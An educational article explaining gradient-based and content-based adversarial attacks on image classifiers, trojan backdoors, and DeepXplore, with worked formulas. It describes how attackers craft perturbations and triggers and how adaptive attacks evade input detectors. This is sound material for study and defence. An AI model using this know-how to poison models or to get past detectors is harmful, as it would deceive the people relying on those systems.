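# Gradient-based and content-based adversarial attacks, and what detectors miss

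## What are adversarial inputs, backdoors and detectors?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a scan of a handwritten 7, and an attacker wants it to label the scan as a 3. The attacker could add noise too faint for a person to notice, chosen pixel by pixel to push the classifier towards the wrong label. Another attacker might find a brightness at which the classifier fails and brighten the whole scan to that level. A third might tamper with the classifier so that it labels any scan with a small white square in the corner as a 3, then add the square to this scan. A person would still see a 7 in all three altered scans.

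The noisy scan and the brightened scan are adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong although a person would still judge them correctly. The stamped scan also fits that description, but it works only because the model has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has added by altering the model's weights or training data. A model with a backdoor is called "trojaned", and the white square is the trigger that activates the backdoor. A detector is a system that flags suspicious inputs while the classifier is in use. The question is which of the three alterations it notices. In *NIC*, which presents a detector of the same name, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) called noise like that in the first scan "gradient based" and the brightening and the stamp "content based". They believed they were the first to try detecting content-based attacks.

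### Classifiers and gradients

A grey-scale image is a list of numbers, one per pixel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier is a function F that takes such a list, x, and returns a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In a neural network, the function consists of layers of simple calculations, whose weights are set by training. The layers produce a raw score, or logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) stands for the logits. The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. Ma and colleagues largely follow this notation.

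Training also needs a measure of error, the loss J(x, y). A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label y. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gives 10%. Developers train a network by working out how the loss changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss.

An attacker can apply the same calculation to the input, holding the weights fixed and computing how the loss changes with each pixel. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ. It contains one number per pixel, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure already used in training, computes all these numbers in one backward pass through the network, but it requires access to the weights. An attacker without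 that access can often train a substitute model and make adversarial examples for it, because examples made for one model frequently fool another.

### Measuring the size of a change

Searching for faint changes requires a way to measure faintness, and most of the literature uses one of three distances between the original x and the altered x′. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

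Changing a four-pixel image from x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6) to x′ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) alters its pixels by +0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0. Two pixels differ, so the L0 distance is 2. The L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L∞ distance is 0.4. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose size under one of these distances stays below a set limit, usually written ε.

The distances rank the three altered scans very differently. Assume a scan of 28 by 28 pixels, with a dark background at 0.2 and pale ink at 0.7:

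| Change to the scan | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.01, up or down, on every pixel | 784 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.2 | 784 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| White 5-by-5 square on the background | 25 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

An L∞ limit of 0.03 would allow the noise but neither of the other changes, while an L0 limit of 30 would allow only the square. The brightened scan is furthest from the original in L2, but few people would consider it heavily altered. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three distances matches human perception perfectly.

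### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient-based attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Its formula is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where y is the correct label. For each pixel, the attacker looks only at whether the gradient is positive or negative, and moves the pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. No pixel moves by more than ε, so this is an attack under the L∞ distance.

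This example works through one attack step on a small linear classifier that distinguishes 7s from 3s. The classifier computes the score w·x + b, with weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2) and b = −1, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into the probability of a 7. The image x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6) is a 7. Its score is 0.4 − 0.5 + 2.7 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.4, which gives a 60% probability of a 7. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is −(1 − 0.60)·w, or roughly (−0.8, 0.4, −1.2, 0.8), with signs (−, +, −, +). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the altered image (0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7). The score falls to −0.4 and the probability of a 7 to 40%, so the classifier labels the image a 3.

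Each pixel moved by only 0.1, but all four changes lowered the score, by 0.8 in total. Goodfellow and colleagues generalized this by showing that if each of an image's n pixels moves by ε and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε·m·n. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. With 784 pixels and the same average weight of 2, a step of 1/255, the smallest that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, would shift the score by about 6.

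For a linear two-class model of this kind, no change within the same L∞ limit does more damage than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and the digits were visibly altered but still readable. In their best-known example, ε = 0.007 was enough to fool GoogLeNet, a deep network for photographs. It classified the original picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

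Ma and colleagues print a minus sign in front of ε, but the original formula has a plus. The plus is correct for an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer will do, because the attacker wants to raise the loss for the correct label. Ma and colleagues describe the attack as untargeted, so their minus moves the image the wrong way. In the example above, it would give (0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.5) and raise the probability of a 7 to 77%. A minus is correct for a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss for t. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), gives both versions. The error probably comes from Carlini and Wagner, who print the minus with an explicit target label; Ma and colleagues kept the sign and left out the label.

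### Stronger searches

In a deep network the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the image, so a single large step can miss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested FGSM on 50,000 photographs. Even the smallest steps they tried roughly halved the accuracy of Inception v3, another deep network, but larger steps did little more until the noise began to destroy the picture itself. Several other attacks search more carefully:

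- The basic iterative method (BIM), from the same paper, takes many small FGSM steps and after each one clips every pixel back to within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail, is nearly the same procedure started from random points within the limit.
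- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, computed from the logits, that reaches zero once the model gives the attacker's chosen answer; it has separate versions for L0, L2 and L∞.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the network as linear near the current image, takes the shortest L2 step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the answer changes.
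- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses gradients to score how much each pixel would raise the target class and lower the others, then alters the highest-scoring pixels a few at a time, which keeps L0 small.

Which change is smallest depends on the distance measure. For the four-pixel classifier, DeepFool's step to the boundary has an L2 length of 0.094, compared with 0.1 for an FGSM step just large enough to reach the same boundary. But DeepFool moves one pixel by 0.067, while FGSM moves each pixel by ε = 0.05, so FGSM's change is smaller in L∞.

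### Attacks on the input and attacks on the model

None of the attacks in the list changes the model. At run time, the attacker controls an input and looks for an error that the model already makes. The attacker who stamps the scan instead creates the error beforehand, by changing the model or the data it learns from. In the trojaning attack that Ma and colleagues tested, the attacker derives a trigger from the model and then retrains part of the model on a mixture of ordinary and stamped images. The retrained model is meant to work as before on images without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test would give the defender little warning.

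Some tools look for backdoors by inspecting the model or its training data before the model is used. A detector, in the sense used here, examines inputs as they arrive, so it has a chance to catch a backdoor only when a stamped image comes in.

Research on adversarial examples has mostly set backdoors aside. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, places them outside the scope of such defences, along with changes large enough to alter what an image means. It restricts attackers because an unrestricted one can get past any defence, and because a limit on distance gives researchers a problem they can state and measure. It also calls the norm-bounded setting highly limited and a poor match for real threats. The brightened scan does not fit this scheme well, because it is far from the original in L2 but has the same meaning.

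### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector typically computes a score for each input, sometimes from the image alone and sometimes from the activity inside the classifier, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attack inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study of ten detectors, therefore recommends reporting both rates, preferably as a curve showing how one changes with the other.

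Whether a false positive rate of 5% is tolerable depends on how common attacks are. Published detectors have similar rates. Ma and colleagues report rates below 4% in most of their tests and below 15% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% catches 95 of the attacks but also flags 4,995 harmless images, so fewer than 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real. Catching all 100 attacks would barely help, because the share of real alarms would still be under 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alarms real.

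Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about computer networks. In his example, 20 of every million log entries belong to an intrusion. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He expected staff to start ignoring the alarms well before the false positive rate reached one in a thousand. When attacks are more common, a larger share of alarms is genuine. If one image in ten were an attack, the detector with rates of 95% and 5% would be right in about two thirds of its alarms. But a benchmark can't establish how common attacks are in practice, and test sets often contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a working system would meet.

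A detection rate also applies only to the attacks used to measure it. An attacker who knows about the detector can design an attack to evade it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works, and subject only to the stated limits on what the attacker may do. Against a detector, the attacker usually minimises a loss that is low only when the classifier gives the wrong answer and the detector's score stays under its threshold. Gradient descent can often meet both conditions at once, because many detectors also have gradients. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that adaptive attacks have become the standard way to evaluate defences, but that no automatic recipe exists and each attack needs tuning to the defence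 in question. An adaptive attack doesn't have to use gradients. Someone brightening the scan of the 7 could try one brightness after another until the classifier misreads the digit and the detector raises no alarm.

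## What separates a gradient-based attack from a content-based one?

Ma and colleagues define a gradient-based attack with a formula. Starting from an image x that the model classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a valid image x′ such that

C(x′) ≠ C(x) and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where Δ is a distance such as L0, L2 or L∞. They give no formula for a content-based attack. They describe it as a change that suits the content of the picture and imitates something in the world, such as a watermark or the black spots that dirt leaves on a camera lens. The attacker doesn't need to calculate Δ, which is often large.

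Of the eleven attacks tested, seven are gradient-based: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, JSMA and three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The other four are content-based: the trojaning attack and three attacks from DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks. DeepXplore's lighting attack brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount. Its rectangle patch covers one small area with content that can differ from image to image, and its dirt attack adds several tiny black rectangles.

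In slides about the same work, Ma and colleagues call the two classes "pervasive" perturbations, which alter the image at the level of pixels, and "semantic based" perturbations, which change one or a few regions. These names fit the list less well, because lighting counts as semantic even though it changes every pixel, and JSMA counts as pervasive even though it changes only a few.

### Both classes use gradients

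The formula for a gradient-based attack doesn't contain a gradient. Ma and colleagues mention gradients only in their prose, as the way attackers search for x′. But attackers also use gradients to search for content-based changes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses gradient ascent on the input and adjusts the gradient at each step to satisfy a domain constraint, a rule that keeps the altered image realistic. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) computes its trigger by gradient descent before retraining the model. So all four content-based attacks use the model's gradients at some stage.

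An attacker who accepts a domain constraint usually has to make a larger change, because they can't choose the most damaging direction for each pixel. In the four-pixel FGSM example, the gradient of the classifier's loss was roughly (−0.8, 0.4, −1.2, 0.8), and FGSM changed each pixel according to its own sign. DeepXplore's lighting rule uses only the sign of the average, −0.2, so it darkens all four pixels. (DeepXplore's actual objective compares several models, but the rule works the same way on the loss of one.) With a step of 0.1, lighting lowers the score by only 0.2, compared with FGSM's 0.8, because darkening the second and fourth pixels raises the score. The classifier still gives a 55% probability of a 7. Lighting would need a step of 0.2 to reach the boundary between the classes, while FGSM needs 0.05.

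A distance limit and a domain constraint are both meant to keep the correct answer the same. Pei and colleagues point out that earlier attacks had to keep their changes tiny or have people check the resulting images. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that the distance limit is conventional because two images that are close enough by one of these distance measures look alike, although images that look alike aren't always close.

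Neither kind of limit is reliable by itself. Adding 0.8 to every pixel of the scanned 7 obeys the lighting rule but leaves a blank white square. An L0 limit of 30 lets an attacker change 30 pixels, which is enough to erase a top bar that is 15 pixels long and two thick and leave something closer to a 1.

### Three questions about an attack

Since gradients don't separate the classes, it is more informative to ask three things about each attack:

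- How does the attacker find the change?
- What limits the change?
- Does the attacker alter only the input, or the model as well?

| Attack | Class in the NIC paper | How the attacker finds the change | What limits the change | What the attacker alters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Gradient-based | One step along the signs of the gradient | L∞ of at most ε | Input |
| BIM | Gradient-based | Many small FGSM steps | L∞ of at most ε | Input |
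| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Gradient-based | Gradient descent | L∞, made as small as possible | Input |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Gradient-based | Gradient descent | L2, made as small as possible | Input |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Gradient-based | Gradient descent | L0, made as small as possible | Input |
| DeepFool | Gradient-based | Gradient steps to the nearest class boundary | L2, made as small as possible | Input |
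| JSMA | Gradient-based | Gradients rank the pixels | L0, kept small | Input |
| Lighting | Content-based | Gradient ascent | Same shift for every pixel | Input |
| Rectangle patch | Content-based | Gradient ascent | One small rectangle | Input |
| Dirt | Content-based | Gradient ascent | Several tiny patches, darkening only | Input |
| Trojaning | Content-based | Gradient descent for the trigger, then stamping | Shape, position and transparency of the stamp | Model and input |

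Every attack in the table uses gradients, so gradient use doesn't separate the two classes. The limits match the NIC paper's split exactly, since the seven gradient-based attacks restrict a distance and the four content-based ones restrict the form of the change. The last column separates only trojaning from the other ten attacks. Targeting doesn't separate the classes either, because both include targeted attacks. Trojaning is a targeted content-based attack, while JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks are targeted and gradient-based.

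An attacker can plant a backdoor without computing the trigger. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier attack called BadNets, in which the attacker stamps a chosen pattern on some of the training images and gives those images the wrong label. The model learns to associate the pattern with that label during ordinary training. A stamped image from BadNets and one from the trojaning attack could look much the same to a detector, even though only the trojaning attacker used gradients to design the stamp.

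### The adversarial patch

An adversarial patch is a conspicuous image, often a printed sticker, that makes a classifier report a chosen class when it appears in the scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana on it, which the network VGG16 classified as a banana with 97% confidence. When they put their sticker on the table, VGG16 reported a toaster with 99% confidence. They had designed the patch p by using gradient descent to maximise

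E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))],

where ŷ is the target class and A(p, x, l, t) is the image x with the patch pasted at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size. E stands for the average over many images, locations and transformations, so the patch has to work in scenes the attacker hasn't seen. Brown and colleagues also trained a patch on four networks and tested it on a fifth. All of their patches worked much better than a picture of a real toaster.

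Like DeepXplore's rectangle, the patch is confined to one area but can change that area by any amount. A disguised version has a distance limit, ‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε, which keeps the patch close to a harmless-looking starting picture. The limit doesn't restrict how much the patch differs from the part of the scene it covers, so the photograph can still change a great deal. Patches don't require gradients either. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defence paper, describes PatchAttack, which finds patches by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, without access to the model's internals.

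An adversarial patch works on an unmodified model, while a trojan trigger needs a backdoor in the model. Ma and colleagues treat the two as the same type of attack because a detector has no information about whether the model has a backdoor or what the trigger looks like. That is reasonable for a system that only checks inputs as they arrive, since in both cases it receives a picture with a strange patch on it.

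The difference matters more for other defences. Azizi and colleagues argue that methods for making a model robust to adversarial examples won't work against a backdoor, because the attacker has already compromised the training. Someone who discovers a trojaned model can discard it, but replacing a clean model with another copy doesn't stop adversarial patches. Tools that inspect models can also confuse the two attacks. Azizi and colleagues found that even clean text classifiers have "universal" perturbations that change the answer for most inputs, and a tool can mistake these for a trigger.

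### Scattered pixels, rotations and colours

JSMA is hard to classify by appearance, because its few strong changes to a scanned digit could look like specks of dirt. DeepXplore's patches can also satisfy a small L0 limit, since a 5-by-5 rectangle changes at most 25 pixels, however different its contents are from the original. But JSMA can combine pixels from anywhere in the image, while the rectangle's pixels must be next to each other.

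The slides by Ma and colleagues also group attacks by the unusual activity they cause inside a network, which cuts across the two classes. They list FGSM, BIM and the L∞ version of Carlini-Wagner with lighting, rectangle and dirt, as attacks that disturb activity within individual layers. JSMA, DeepFool and the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner are grouped with trojaning because they disturb the relation between one layer and the next. The paper's results for dirt fit this grouping less clearly, since checks on individual layers alone did not catch it very well. Still, an attack's class does not determine which of NIC's checks should catch it.

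Rotations and small shifts also fit the description of a content-based change, though they are not among the eleven attacks. They happen whenever someone holds a camera at a slight angle, and they can produce large L2 distances. Suppose the scanned 7 had a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and two wide, with ink at 0.7 on a background of 0.2. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels by 0.5 each, which gives an L2 distance of about 3.2, more than ten times that of the faint noise.

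Gradients are a poor way to search for these changes. Engstrom and colleagues described each change by an angle and two shifts, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image. Their gradient attack took 200 steps. Their grid search tried five values for each shift and 31 angles, or 775 combinations, and was much more effective. It reduced the accuracy of standard networks from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. The loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and following the gradient often leads to a minor one. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms the advantage of the grid. Trying 775 images takes little compute, but a comparable grid over hundreds of independent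 pixels would be infeasible.

Attackers search for colour changes both with and without gradients. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same random amounts, left brightness unchanged, and tried up to 1,000 combinations per image. VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. For more than 14% of the images, the first random change of hue was enough to fool the model. The attack in *Natural Color Fool* (2022) instead uses the gradient of a substitute model to refine its colours.

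Some colour attacks have a distance limit. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes a variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack that replaces the usual distance with a measure of how different two colours look to people. This variant meets the NIC paper's definition of a gradient-based attack, because Δ in that definition can be any distance function, but it can change colours in ways that a limit on raw pixel values would rule out.

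### "Semantic" and "unrestricted" adversarial examples

Researchers have other names for changes that go beyond a small distance. Hosseini and Poovendran define a semantic adversarial example as an image x* for which

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x),

where Ω stands for human vision and F for the model's answer. Taken literally, this includes FGSM's faint noise, since a person sees the same digit with or without it. Their explanation narrows the term to smooth, natural-looking images. Other work uses "semantic" for a set of everyday changes: *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (2023) lists hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. That list would cover DeepXplore's lighting attack but not its dirt or a trojan stamp.

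"Unrestricted" usually means that the attacker ignores L0, L2 and L∞ limits on the pixels. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing how natural such images look to people, found earlier descriptions imprecise and proposed a formal definition. It starts with an image that has one correct label, which the model gets right, and a transformation that no such limit on the pixels describes. The altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example if:

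- the label that people most often give it is the same as for the original;
- the model gives it a different label;
- people's average rating of how modified it looks is within a set tolerance of their rating for original images.

The tolerance was 0.2 in their experiments. Their definition allows a distance limit on an image's latent representation, a compressed description from which a generator can rebuild the picture. A small change to that description can alter many pixels substantially.

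The requirement about people's ratings makes this category narrower than the NIC paper's content-based class. An obvious stamp or a black rectangle would probably fail it, even when everyone can still read the digit. Yet Fazlija and colleagues use the heading "Unrestricted (Content-Based) Attacks" for their review of earlier work, as though the terms were interchangeable. In a study with 346 participants, they tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models, which generate images by turning noise into a picture step by step. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified, so several well-known attacks called "unrestricted" generally don't meet the definition when it is applied strictly.

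*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses "content-based" in a different sense from the NIC paper. Its method maps a photograph into the space of natural images learned by the generator Stable Diffusion, then searches that space for a version that fools the classifier. Unlike putting a stamp in a corner, this can vary many aspects of the picture's content at once, and it aims for a photorealistic result. Newer attacks of this type often use gradients directly. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes one that adds a perturbation computed from the target model's gradient at each generation step.

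In *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) go further and generate adversarial images from a text description, with no original photograph, so there is no x from which to measure Δ(x, x′). They guide the generator with the target model's gradients but still use "traditional gradient-based attack methods" to mean methods with a limited range of perturbation. The NIC paper's use of "gradient-based" is therefore a common shorthand.

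### Is the two-way label useful?

The case for keeping the label is that it reflects a real difference in how attackers limit their changes, and experiments show that this difference matters. Hosseini and Poovendran also tested a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small L∞ changes. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4% under colour shifts, almost as low as that of the ordinary network. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that training networks to resist L∞ changes did not make them robust to rotations. These results concern classifiers rather than detectors, but they are a good reason to test detectors on both kinds of change. Ma and colleagues introduced the label for that purpose, after noting that most work on detection had focused on gradient-based attacks. The label also suits a system that receives only the incoming image and can't distinguish a patch from a trigger.

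The argument for dropping the distinction is that both names can mislead readers. A reader could assume that content-based attacks don't need access to the model, or that hiding the model's gradients would stop only gradient-based attacks. Among the content-based attacks, DeepXplore and the trojaning attack require access to the weights, whereas the colour shifts and the grid of rotations need only the model's outputs. The content-based class also includes both brightened images and images stamped to trigger a backdoor, and a detector's success on one is weak evidence that it will catch the other.

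The labels work well enough as names for the two groups of attacks that Ma and colleagues tested, but they are less useful for predicting how a detector will handle other attacks. Knowing what limits the change to the input and whether the attacker has altered the model helps more with that prediction.

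## How does DeepXplore find changes of lighting and occlusion that cause errors?

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to test neural networks before people rely on them. It became an "attack" only when others, including Ma and colleagues, used its images to test detectors. DeepXplore addresses the difficulty of labelling test data. Developers usually test a network on examples that people have labelled by hand, which tend to leave out rare situations. Even experts can find labelling hard. For example, a security specialist may have to run a program to find out whether it is malicious.

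DeepXplore needs no labels because it compares several models that do the same job. Programmers had already used this method, called differential testing, to find bugs in C compilers and PDF viewers. Suppose three models read a scan as a 7, and one of them switches to a 3 when the scan gets brighter. At least one model is probably wrong about the brighter scan. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a driving network correctly steered left on one image of a road but steered right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

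### Neuron coverage

Programmers often judge a set of tests by its code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run. It reveals little about a neural network, because nearly every input passes through the same code. Ten random inputs reached 100% code coverage on all fifteen models that Pei and colleagues examined.

They proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. A neuron is one of the units that make up a layer, and it outputs a single number for each input. It counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold t. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates:

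coverage(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons),

where T is the set of test inputs and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for input x. If a network has five neurons, one picture activates the first and second, and another activates the second and third, the two pictures together cover three of the five, or 60%.

The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x". Taken literally, the paper's version would count only the second neuron in the example, and adding more pictures could never raise the coverage. Elsewhere, Pei and colleagues call a neuron covered if its output passes the threshold "for at least one input", and only that definition fits their results. With a threshold of 0.75, ten random pictures of digits covered 26% to 33% of the neurons in their three classifiers, while the full test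 set of 10,000 covered 58% to 84%. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also gives the "at least one" definition.

Neuron coverage is based on the idea that different neurons respond to different features, so inputs that activate new neurons test new parts of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues found some support for this in one digit classifier, where two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their roughly 84 active neurons, compared with 46 for images of different digits.

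### The objective

DeepXplore searches for an input that makes one model disagree with the others and also activates a neuron that no earlier test has activated. It starts from an input, called a seed, that all the models assign to the same class c. It picks one model at random, F_j, and then changes the input x to increase

Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ · f_n(x),

where the sum runs over all the models except F_j.

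- The first term adds up the probabilities that the other models give to the original class, so increasing it keeps their answers where they are.
- The second term subtracts the probability that F_j gives to that class. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on changing F_j's answer.
- The third term is the output of a neuron n that is still inactive. A larger λ₂ puts more weight on coverage.

Suppose three models each give a scan a 90% probability of being a 7, and λ₁ is 1. The first two terms come to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change of lighting lowers the probability to 30% for the chosen model and to 80% and 70% for the other two, the total rises to 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.2. With λ₂ at 0.1, the value Pei and colleagues used for images, raising the inactive neuron's output from 0 to 0.5 would add only 0.05.

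### The search

The search is gradient ascent on the input. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel.
2. Alter the gradient so that it obeys the domain constraint.
3. Add the altered gradient, multiplied by a step size s, to the image.
4. Check whether the models still agree. If they do, start another round from the new image.

When the models disagree, DeepXplore saves the image as a test, records which neurons the image activated, and moves on to another seed. It stops when the saved tests reach the coverage the user chose.

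Because DeepXplore alters the gradient before each step, the image satisfies the constraint throughout the search and needs no correction at the end.

### The three image constraints

Take a four-by-four image for which the gradient of the objective is

```
 3  −1  −2   0
 1  −2  −4  −1
 2   0  −1  −3
 1  −1   2  −2
```

Positive entries favour brightening a pixel and negative ones favour darkening it. The three constraints turn this gradient into the following changes, which DeepXplore then multiplies by the step size:

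```
Lighting            Rectangle           Dirt
−1  −1  −1  −1       3  −1   0   0       0  −1  −2   0
−1  −1  −1  −1       1  −2   0   0       0  −2  −4   0
−1  −1  −1  −1       0   0   0   0       0   0   0   0
−1  −1  −1  −1       0   0   0   0       0   0   0   0
```

The lighting constraint uses only the sign of the average, as in the four-pixel example earlier. Here the average is −0.5, so the whole image gets darker, even the top left pixel, whose entry is 3.

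The rectangle constraint keeps the gradient inside one block, here the two-by-two square in the top left corner, and sets it to zero everywhere else. Two of the block's pixels get brighter and two get darker, so the patch can be patterned. Pei and colleagues meant the patch to imitate something blocking part of the camera's view, by accident or on purpose.

Under the dirt constraint, DeepXplore picks one tiny square in each round, and several squares build up over the search. The constraint is meant only to darken, so DeepXplore leaves a square alone if its average gradient is positive. The square in the top row above averages −2.25, so it gets darker, while the one in the bottom left corner averages 0.5 and would not change. However, the rule as printed doesn't fully prevent brightening. The bottom right square averages −1 but contains an entry of 2, so applying the gradient there unchanged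 would brighten one pixel.

Pei and colleagues wrote similar rules for files. When DeepXplore alters an Android app to fool a malware classifier, it may only add entries to the app's manifest, which lists the app's components and permissions. The app therefore keeps the permissions it needs to work.

### Lighting has only one free number

For a given seed image, a lighting change depends on only one number, the size of the brightness shift. Someone could therefore find the same errors without a gradient by trying one shift after another. Pei and colleagues used a step size of 10 for images, which on a pixel scale from 0 to 255 leaves about 50 shifts to try, half of them darker and half brighter. Engstrom and colleagues' grid of rotations worked for a similar reason, because it varied only three numbers.

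Using the gradient saves time. Pei and colleagues estimate that one prediction and one gradient computation take about 120 milliseconds in total on VGG-16. Running 50 brightness shifts through three such models would therefore take at most 18 seconds, and less in practice because a scan needs only the predictions. With the same step size, DeepXplore found its first disagreement on photographs in about one second on average. But a scan finds any error on its grid, while the gradient search can miss one by moving towards brighter images when the only error is at a darker level, or by going back and forth between two brightness levels. A scan also works without access to the weights, so hiding the gradients from an attacker would do little to prevent lighting attacks.

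An attacker can't try every combination for the rectangle, because a 10-by-10 patch on a colour photograph has 300 values to set. Dirt is harder to search than lighting but easier than the rectangle. An attacker could place black squares at random and check the result, but three two-by-two squares can be placed on a 28-by-28-pixel scan in about 64 million ways, even before varying how dark they are.

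### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested three models on each of five datasets, starting each run from 2,000 random seeds:

| Data | Models | Inputs causing disagreement, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
| Photographs from ImageNet | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Road images from a moving car | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
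| PDF files | Three malware classifiers | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps | Three malware classifiers | 2,000 for each |

These counts are high for models that did well on ordinary tests. All three digit classifiers were at least 98.3% accurate. Accuracy also didn't predict the count well. LeNet-4's count was more than twice LeNet-5's, although their accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point.

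The counts for images come from lighting alone, because Pei and colleagues used the other two image constraints only to produce sample pictures. The paper therefore shows that rectangles and dirt can cause errors, but not how often. The lighting rule limits the total change in brightness only by the range of pixel values. A count of 1,969 out of 2,000 means that the models nearly always disagreed at some brightness, possibly one that a camera would rarely record. Pei and colleagues also chose the search settings partly to find as many disagreements as possible.

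DeepXplore found an average of one error-causing input per second on a laptop, according to its abstract. Finding the first disagreement took well under a second for digits, road images and PDF files, between one and nine seconds for photographs depending on the settings, and roughly six to eight seconds for Android apps. Later disagreements from the same seed were easier to find than the first, which may explain the low overall average.

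Pei and colleagues also compared DeepXplore's inputs with equal numbers of random test inputs and of adversarial examples. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the random inputs and 33.2% more than the adversarial examples. The adversarial examples therefore covered only slightly more neurons than the random inputs, even though they were designed to cause errors.

To test whether the new inputs could help repair a model, DeepXplore added 100 of them to the 60,000 training images for the digit classifiers and trained for five more epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with 100 random or adversarial inputs, and the abstract's "up to 3%" refers to this comparison. The original classifiers were already at least 98.3% accurate, so they could gain at most 1.7 percentage points.

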